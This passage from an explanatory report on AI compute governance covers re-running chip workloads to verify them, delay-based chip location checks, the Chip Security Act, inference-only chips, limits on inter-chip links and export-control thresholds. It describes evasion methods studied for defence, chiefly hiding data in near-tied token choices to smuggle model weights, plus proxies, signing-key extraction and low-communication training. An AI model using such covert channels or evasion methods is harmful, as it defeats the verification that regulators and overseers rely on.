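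*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites tests in which varying the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation changed the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights by up to nine percentage points. Training has the same problem, since small differences in the weights grow with every step. A verifier who ignored these differences would regularly accuse honest operators.

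### Using the same hardware

Cankaya and colleagues report that many inference systems already give identical results if the chip, software and batch size are the same. For a re-run to match, the operator has to log which prompts ran together and how it divided the model among its chips. *Vosti* (2026) shows that a server may also split a long prompt into pieces, or delete part of its key-value cache and recalculate it, so the software has to control these choices as well as the order of additions.

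If the verifier suspects the manufacturer, using the same type of chip brings back the risk of a backdoor. One answer is to monitor everything that enters and leaves the trusted cluster. Another is to run some of the work on a different manufacturer's chips and check that the results are close.

### Allowing small differences

A verifier could instead learn how much honest results vary and flag any that differ by more. *DiFR* (2025) does this for inference. A chatbot normally chooses at random among several likely tokens, but with the same seed and the same probabilities it makes the same choice. DiFR therefore compares the operator's tokens with those chosen by a trusted copy of the model using the same seed. If the operator is honest, most tokens should match, and the rest should be ones the trusted copy almost chose.

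The researchers tested whether this method could detect an operator secretly running a 4-bit compressed version of the model. With no more than 300 tokens, the test reached an AUC above 0.999, meaning the compressed model looked more suspicious than an honest one in over 99.9% of comparisons. This matters for compute accounting because an operator who claims to run the full model but runs a compressed version has spare capacity for hidden work.

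The allowance also lets a cheating operator send secret messages. When two tokens are almost equally likely, either one will pass, so the operator can encode information in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method can carry about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls every answer, but the rate is far higher than for the other leaks they examined. Faking hardware failures, for instance, would reveal only about 1,000 bits a day.

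### Making results match exactly

This leak would disappear if honest results always matched bit for bit. One way to do this is to use whole numbers, which chips can add in any order without rounding. Baker and colleagues call this the simplest solution for inference, though the software still has to handle overflow consistently. Suppose a chip can store only numbers from −128 to 127 and stores anything larger as 127. Then (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, because 127 + 50 is stored as 127, but 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127.

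Another way is to write software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed, while *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its version keeps 95 to 98% of normal speed on Hopper GPUs. DeepSeek has used fixed-order software throughout its V4 model, which suggests that the method can work at large scale. Because mismatches are rare, *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with ordinary fast software, checks them with a fixed-order version and goes back if it finds a difference.

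Matching results on different chips is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) got identical results for a model's main matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but leaves matching results on other manufacturers' chips as an open problem. *Hawkeye* (2026) tries to reproduce the exact rounding of Nvidia's matrix units on a CPU, which could let a verifier check work done on an Nvidia chip without owning one.

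*OPEN-1B* goes further, with a tool that can repeat any step of the Open-1B model's pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and CPUs from several manufacturers. A verifier could then use hardware that the operator had no part in making. But the original run has to use reproducible arithmetic from the beginning, so this doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

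### In-house chips

Work done on Google's TPUs is easier to repeat exactly than work done on GPUs. GPU software often adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, because waiting would be slower, so the total can differ slightly between runs. TPUs have long been deterministic, and according to Baker and colleagues, Google relied on this when it trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic systems. Google should therefore be able to repeat a training segment on its own TPUs and get exactly the same weights.

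An outside verifier has more trouble, because it can't easily buy a TPU. If it rented some from Google to check Google's work, Google would still control the supposedly trusted cluster. The verifier could imitate the TPU's arithmetic in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as using the real one. In the earlier example, 300 checks repeated 0.3% of the training run. Running those checks in emulation would take 30 times as much computation as the whole run. Emulating a few individual matrix multiplications might still be feasible.

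Google could hand over a few racks of TPUs for the verifier to keep in a secure building. The verifier could connect them to its own CPUs and network equipment, so that a backdoor could not receive instructions from Google. Alternatively, the verifier could convert the program to run on GPUs and accept small differences in the results. Both options need Google's help, the second because the verifier would have to understand Google's software well enough to know that the converted program does the same thing. If outside customers start to own TPUs, a verifier could borrow some from a company with no stake in the result.

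### Chips with a fixed order of execution

Work done on Groq's LPU should be easier to re-run, because the chip's schedule is fixed and the same compiled program should add the same numbers in the same order every time. A verifier with that program and another LPU could demand an exact match. It could also read the order of additions from the program, which would help it write a version for other hardware, though it would still need to know exactly how the LPU rounds. These advantages are inferred from the design, not from tests. If the program handles several prompts at once, the operator would also have to log which ones ran together.

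On an FPGA, the configuration file determines the order of additions and usually the rounding. A verifier with the file can load it onto their own FPGA of the same model or simulate the circuit. The simulation would be slow, but the verifier wouldn't have to guess how the chip works.

A hardwired chip such as Taalas's HC1 leaves the least to reproduce. The verifier needs a second chip with the same model, along with the operator's prompts, adapters and random seeds. The results should match exactly if the circuit always adds numbers in the same order. It probably does, but Taalas has kept much of the design secret. Without a second HC1, the verifier could run the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a GPU, but it would need the HC1's compressed version of the weights. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a different answer came from the compression or from an undeclared adapter.

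## Tracking where chips are

Sensors and re-running only help a verifier who knows where the chips are. A GPU can change hands several times after it leaves the manufacturer, and some end up in countries where their sale is illegal. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But the agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has no reliable way to learn where a chip goes after export, a technology policy researcher said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

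Smuggling is the main reason for tracking chips. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, describes the usual scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company legally imports GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a report from an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, adds that Chinese universities acquire restricted chips.

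Estimates of the scale of smuggling vary widely. Nvidia says the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, but that excludes any smuggling prosecutors missed. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled GPUs provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

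### Timing a signed reply

The leading proposal, delay-based location verification, uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The verifier chooses a "landmark" server that it trusts and whose location it knows.
2. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as it does in attestation, and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
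5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If v is that speed and t is the round-trip time, the distance d to the chip is limited by

d ≤ v·t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km. The real distance is probably much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious verifier might still assume 300 km per millisecond, since radio signals travel faster than light in fibre. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

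Suppose an operator says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 km away, gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. Hainan, an island province in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there, even at the cautious speed. The check is much harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, or less than a millisecond at the cautious speed.

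Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The result is still much less precise than GPS, but GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that timed replies are precise enough for export controls and harder to fake than GPS signals.

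### How an operator could cheat

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports critics' concern that a state could defeat the check with proxies or artificial delays. An artificial delay doesn't help much, because it can only make the chip seem farther from the server. That widens the area where the chip could be, so the reply no longer supports the operator's claim. A proxy in Malaysia wouldn't help either if the key is in China, because the proxy would have to forward the random number to the chip and wait for the signature, which would delay the reply.

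Proxies do defeat the cruder method of looking up where an internet address is registered. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs at addresses registered in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that the chips could be elsewhere, because their owner might be routing traffic through China.

The more serious attack is to extract the key, which would let an operator put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia and run the GPU in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

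A chip also has to be switched on and connected to reply. Some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, though inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

### Inspections and sworn statements

An inspector can examine chips that are switched off or still in boxes. But visits take a lot of labour, and an operator can move the chips afterwards. Inspectors can also be fooled. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a US case about an intermediary that bought roughly $2.5 billion of servers, in which prosecutors allege that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A replica would fail a timed check because it couldn't sign the reply.

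A company could instead swear that its chips are where they should be. This is of little use with a shell company that plans to disappear, but it works better with an established company, which has assets and a reputation to lose if someone proves it lied.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that timed checks were the cheapest of the three options, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. Timed checks save money over inspections because one server can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling. The saving over sworn statements is more surprising, but a company can't honestly swear to the location of every chip without paying someone to count them.

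IAPS originally estimated that a timed system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 GPUs at $30,000 each. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, so a full system might not need many new ones.

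The methods work best together. Timed checks could cover most chips cheaply, and inspectors could visit only the sites where chips failed to reply or replied too slowly. This would require a register of who owns each chip, which IAPS also recommends, to show which chips should reply.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version.

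The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July version of the bill, allows site audits as alternatives to timed replies, as well as regular certifications from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. Critics called this unrealistic because redesigning a chip takes two to three years. But recent Nvidia GPUs already contain a signing key, and IAPS thinks a software update could be ready in as little as six months. An August version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allows a year and requires only technology that is already feasible.

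The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to keep it in the final package with minimal changes, as had the last committee chairman whose approval it needed. At that point Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

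The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

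The H100 demonstration supports Foster, at least for Nvidia's recent chips. The association's case is stronger on scale and on other manufacturers, whose chips may lack suitable keys. Nobody has yet shown that the method works across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has since built its own location tool. Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, is mainly for managing data centres. The customer installs an open-source program that reads each GPU's telemetry and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Before the launch, TRT World reported that an Nvidia official had said the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The tool supports Hopper and later generations, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio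 per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says it includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Relying on a report from a Hopper chip therefore requires more trust in the customer's software.

While the tool was optional, a smuggler could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had made it mandatory for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would extend the requirement to some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These providers will use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

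Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs it had shipped by October 2025, though many of the others are in the United States. Nvidia has not given a deadline or explained exactly how auditors will verify locations. It has not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

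The requirement should work best on cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, since a shell company that needs only one shipment has much less to lose. Nvidia's commercial interest also differs from a regulator's, because Nvidia earns revenue even from chips that are later diverted. A legal duty to report suspicious cases, as in the Chip Security Act, would make it harder for Nvidia to ignore them.

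### China's fear of a backdoor

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

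A timed check reveals a chip's approximate location without exposing the data the chip is processing or requiring a way to disable it. Fleet Intelligence can't disable GPUs. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, notes that the bill's text forbids interpreting it as requiring a kill switch.

Foreign buyers still have some reason to worry that chips they accept with tracking today could be controlled remotely later. When Foster first described his plans in 2025, Reuters reported that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose a separate law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to check a licence before connecting. CSIS warns that such suspicion could push customers towards other suppliers, as happened in the 1990s when the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys it would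 have held.

### Remote users

Location checks can't show who is using a chip or what for. A GPU in Singapore would reply to a check equally fast whether it was working for an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Chinese companies that can rent chips abroad don't need to smuggle them.

A recent investigation shows that identifying a chip's type does little to establish where it is. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, splitting the job among the chip's processing units. The resulting pattern depends on the number of units, which is 132 on a Hopper GPU and 148 or 152 on the Blackwell versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, a group called UnemploymentLabs found Blackwell patterns in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. The group stressed that this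 doesn't reveal where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The companies might have rented them.

The Commerce Department addressed chip rental in November 2026 with rules that require a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre serving customers from countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority to regulate remote use, The Standard reports. To enforce such rules, cloud companies would have to identify their customers, much as banks do. A customer could still hide behind a shell company, and a correct name wouldn't show what the chips were used for.

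### Which chips need tracking

GPUs need tracking most, because manufacturers sell them to many buyers who can resell them. Hardwired chips could also pass from owner to owner, but a smuggled HC1 would give its new owner little more than a fast way to run Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can already download. The risk would be greater if a company built a secret model into a chip, since anyone who stole the chip could use the model.

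In-house chips such as Google's TPUs mostly stay in their owner's data centres. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly already tracks the TPUs in all its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Smuggling is therefore a smaller problem for these chips, at least until Google sells many TPUs to outside customers.

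A regulator may still not know where Google's TPUs are, because Google has no general duty to publish their locations. Under the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, Google could probably satisfy the requirement for TPUs it sends abroad by certifying that it still controls them. Timed replies from the chips would add little assurance if Google also controlled the signing keys, so a regulator that doubted Google's certification would have to send someone to count the chips.

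## Turning chips built for inference to training

An inference-only chip would run models well but train them so inefficiently that nobody would use it for training. A verifier worried about dangerous new models would have much less to monitor, because it could confirm that a chip was of this type and then do without power probes and training logs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, rate the feasibility of such chips as medium and estimate that development would take one to four years. More work is needed because some chips already sold for inference can also train models.

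### What training needs beyond inference

Training takes more memory than inference. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB to run at 16 bits per weight. Training it with Adam, at 16 bytes per weight, needs about 128 GB before counting activations. The difference matters most on chips that keep everything in on-chip memory. Groq's first LPU had 230 MB of on-chip memory, so the model would need about 70 chips to run and about 560 to train.

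An eightfold increase in memory makes training expensive but not impossible. Groq's current LP30 has about 500 MB of memory, so a rack of 256 holds 128 GB. An operator who only wants to fine-tune a model can avoid most of the increase by training an adapter. An adapter with 80 million weights, 1% as many as the model, needs about 1.3 GB at 16 bytes per weight. The model's weights don't change, so they still take 16 GB, and the total is 17.3 GB plus activations.

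Training also needs more precise numbers than inference does. If a chip can store weights only in multiples of 0.01, an update that should raise a weight from 0.50 to 0.501 has no effect, because the chip rounds the result back to 0.50. A thousand such updates should raise the weight by 1, but the weight stays at 0.50. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020) reported that training generally used floating-point numbers, while 8-bit whole numbers worked reasonably well for inference. The difference has since narrowed. Patel and Singh describe 8-bit floating-point formats as standard on recent hardware for both training and inference.

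The backward pass needs different multiplications too. If a layer computes y = W·x in the forward pass, the backward pass computes

∂L/∂x = Wᵀ · ∂L/∂y

∂L/∂W = ∂L/∂y · xᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows become columns. A TPU can load Wᵀ like any other matrix. Taalas's HC1 probably can't use Wᵀ, because its metal layers fix where each weight sits, and it has nowhere to store a changed W in any case.

Communication may be the hardest requirement to meet. Chips that train one model together normally have to combine their gradients at every step, while chips that run separate copies of a model for different users don't need to communicate with each other.

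### Inferentia and the first TPU

Amazon sells Inferentia2 for inference and Trainium for training. *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) describes Inferentia2 and the first Trainium as nearly the same chip, except that Inferentia2 has two ports for links to other chips and Trainium has four.

According to AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture*, each chip has 32 GB of memory, performs 190 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, and lets programmers add their own operations. Four of these chips could hold the 128 GB in the earlier example, and one server has up to twelve.

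Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 blog post by Chaim Rand, who trained a small image model on Inferentia. His test shows that the chip can do a backward pass, but a test this small doesn't show that anyone could train a leading model on it.

The chip that Amazon sold for training was not much better at large models than the one it sold for inference. Patel and colleagues report that slow networking and software bugs held back both chips, and that the first Trainium was better at inference than at training for large generative models. Amazon used both chips to train simpler models, such as ones that detect credit card fraud. A verifier who relied on the product names would have treated two nearly identical chips as quite different.

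Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, was much closer to a true inference-only chip. It multiplied 8-bit whole numbers and had slow external memory. The second TPU, which Google announced in 2017, could train models and had floating-point arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and direct links to other TPUs.

Google designed a new chip for training rather than converting its old inference chips, so this example doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that inference chips can become training chips. It suggests that a chip can remain very poor at training for its whole life, but that its owner needs only about two years to replace it with one that can train. An agreement that relied on inference-only chips would therefore have to cover new designs as well as existing hardware.

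Newer inference chips may have fewer of Inferentia's weaknesses. OpenAI's Jalapeño can exchange 200 gigabytes per second with other chips across a 2,048-chip system, compared with the 50 gigabytes per second that Patel and colleagues give for an H100 communicating outside its own server. Slow links therefore don't seem to be an obstacle to training on Jalapeño, but the chip's other features may make training difficult, and OpenAI has not reported any training on it.

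### How inefficient the chip would have to be

An operator with enough inefficient chips can still train a large model. Suppose it has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, they would finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. If a restriction made them ten times slower at training, the run would take 29 days. A hundredfold slowdown would make it about 290 days, and a thousandfold one nearly eight years. A slowdown that would deter any company with a choice of chips may therefore be far too small to stop a state that has only one kind.

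Some existing inference chips might already be rigid enough to prevent training, though Scher and Thiergart expect operators to work hard to get around such limits. For instance, the compiler that generates the fixed schedule for Groq's LPU could presumably generate one for a backward pass.

The HC1 is the clearest example of a chip that can't train its own base model. Its buyers also can't switch models, which is a lot to give up for easier monitoring. Manufacturers of programmable chips have little commercial reason to remove the ability to train, so governments would probably have to require or reward its removal.

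### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

Even a chip that cannot compute gradients could do much of the computation for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so an operator could do it on thousands of inference chips and compute the updates on a smaller group of GPUs.

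The share of work that inference chips could take over depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for about 77%.

Generation takes an even larger share of the chips' time, because it often leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data from memory. If chips reach 10% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when training, generation takes 57% of the chip time when the developer trains on every attempt, and 93% when it trains on one in ten. These percentages are illustrative, and real ones vary with the task and the software.

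The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that this has made inference central to developing leading models. Developers also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. IFP doesn't measure what share of total computing this takes.

A hardwired chip could help generate synthetic training data. At Taalas's claimed 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day, though text from its small 2024 model would be of limited use to a leading developer. The HC1 is less suitable for reinforcement learning because the model generating the attempts has to be updated as training proceeds, and the chip could receive those updates only through an adapter.

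A rule against training on certain chips would therefore miss a growing part of the training process. Monitoring would have to track where the chips' output goes, which is much more intrusive than identifying the chips.

### Limiting the links between chips

Instead of designing special chips, governments could restrict the connections between ordinary ones. When groups of chips train a model together, each group usually computes gradients on its own share of the data, and they then combine the results. For a model with 70 billion weights, the gradients take 140 GB at 16 bits each. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, sending them takes

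140 billion bytes / 125 million bytes per second = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes. The H100's usual 50 gigabytes per second would take less than 3 seconds. If the computation for each step takes 6 seconds, the slow link makes the run almost 190 times longer. Inference hardly suffers, because only the users' text has to pass through the link.

Scher and Thiergart work out an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They divide a data centre into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and a slow link to everything else. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes of gradients per second. For inference, it would need to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. They suggest limiting the slow link to 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, which inspectors could check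 by examining the cables and switches without seeing any code or data.

Loading the 405-billion-weight model through such a link would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to know what data crossed the link during those periods, because an operator could use the faster connection to combine the pods' work.

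Treaty proposals have taken up the idea. Article VII of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the risks of superintelligent AI, would let an international agency restrict links to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. If the agency could not verify what the hardware was doing, it could order the owner to switch it off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims only that slow cables prevent training with the algorithms of 2025.

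### Training with less communication

Researchers have been looking for algorithms that can train models over slow connections. In one method, DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their changes. Scher and Thiergart cite a test in which a 150-million-weight model did about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than usual with 125 steps. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold without hurting performance, though only in fine-tuning.

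Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could cut both the number of exchanges and their size by a factor of 100. For the model with 70 billion weights, each exchange would then be 1.4 GB. It would take 11 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and the pods would need only one exchange every 10 minutes, so the limit that made ordinary training almost 190 times slower would have practically no effect.

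The stricter limit of 1 megabit per second is more effective. The same exchange would take about 3 hours for every 10 minutes of computation, so training would be about 19 times slower. If a model this large could also train with 500 steps between exchanges, the slowdown would be less than fourfold. Scher and Thiergart get a slowdown of about 100 times for their larger model, so one limit can't suit models of every size. They also warn that multiplying the two savings is imprecise, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning.

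An operator might instead give each pod a few of the model's layers, so that the pods exchange activations rather than gradients. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the slow link would carry activations for only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with a hundredfold improvement, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's original run.

Any limit on links also leaves each pod able to train a model by itself. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second could do the 3.1 × 10²³ operations that Patel and Singh give for GPT-3 in about 70 days. As algorithms improve, a pod could achieve more with the same computation. Smaller pods would reduce this risk but make inference on large models less efficient.

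The slow link must also be the pod's only link, because a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 megabits per second, would carry far more data than the low-communication methods need. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Models that produce images or video need faster links than text models, so they would require extra monitoring or separate pods. Reinforcement learning could continue to some extent, since the model's attempts leave the pod as text and the new weights could arrive during the full-speed periods.

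The United States has tried a mild restriction on links. Its October 2022 export rules applied to chips that combined high arithmetic speed with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, which Chinese firms could buy for nearly seven months. According to IFP, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and another Nvidia chip, the H20. In October 2023 the government stopped using link speed as a criterion. This history shows that engineers can adapt to a modest limit, but it is weak evidence that they could adapt to a limit of 1 megabit per second, which is over a million times slower.

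Cables are also easy to replace, so a state that abandoned an agreement could restore the fast links and have a training cluster again. Researchers at RAND had earlier proposed manufacturing chips in fixed sets, so that each chip could communicate quickly only with the others in its set. This would be much harder to undo, but it requires new chips, and nobody could adjust the size of the sets when training methods changed. O'Gara and colleagues likewise treat fast links as a good place for verification and enforcement, because training the most advanced models depends on them.

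### How export rules sort chips

American export rules sort chips by their specifications, whatever the manufacturer sells them for. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The rules count a multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations, and use the number format that gives the highest TPP. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

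The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | About 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| H100 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second |
| H200 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |

From October 2023, the rules restricted sales to China of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more could also need a licence, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 fell under the rules only if its density was at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so Nvidia evidently designed it to stay just below both thresholds.

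The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip generates an answer for one user. IFP puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, which is close to what we would expect from the bandwidth alone.

That advantage disappears when many users share the chip. With 16-bit weights, the chip does about one operation per byte for each user. The roofline formula then gives

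H20: min(148, 4.0 · u)

H100: min(989, 3.35 · u)

in trillions of operations per second, where u is the number of users. The H20 reaches its limit at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. This simple estimate leaves out the key-value cache. Each user has a separate cache, so reading it remains limited by bandwidth however many users there are, as Patel and Singh point out. Long conversations therefore favour the H20 for longer than the estimate suggests. For training and for reading prompts, the H100 should be up to 6.7 times faster.

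Chinese companies could also buy a great deal of computing power despite the H20's low TPP. By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. On paper, those chips could do as much arithmetic as 195,000 H100s. IFP argued that a separate rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers should have stopped the sale. To comply with that rule, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. IFP also found signs that Tencent had already used H20s to train a large model, but Tencent hadn't disclosed enough to confirm this.

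Shortly after IFP published this analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports because of the supercomputer rule. That summer, the government agreed to license H20 sales. As a longer-term change, IFP had also proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export thresholds so that they would cover chips that are good at inference.

The Commerce Department added a bandwidth threshold in January 2026, but as part of a rule that made sales to China easier. Under the rule, the department considers licence applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Its B200, at roughly 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits.

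Sellers also have to meet conditions, including a limit on Chinese sales relative to American ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under 1 million H200s under the policy. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, and about five times the computing power of the disputed H20 order. The department's November 2026 rules for data centres serving customers from barred countries deal with who uses the chips, which can't be determined from a chip's specifications.

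TPP measures a chip's arithmetic capacity reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether the chip suits training. Amazon's training chip, Trainium2, does 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 10,700. Jalapeño, which OpenAI built for inference, reaches about 53,600 because its 4-bit arithmetic is very fast. A regulator who used TPP to separate training chips from inference chips would misclassify both.

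The bandwidth threshold also has a gap, because it counts only DRAM, the type of memory in HBM. Groq's LP30 can read about 156,000 gigabytes per second from its on-chip SRAM, 24 times the threshold, but SRAM bandwidth doesn't count. Its TPP is only about 9,800, so one of the fastest inference chips available would appear to fall below both thresholds.

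## Reusing chips when their first job ends

A regulator can classify a new chip correctly and still lose track of what it does later. When a chip's first workload disappears, or newer chips do the work more cheaply, the owner can give the old chip another job, sell it or scrap it. These options depend heavily on the kind of chip, as cryptocurrency mining showed when the biggest use of mining GPUs ended on a single day.

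### GPUs and ASICs after Ethereum mining

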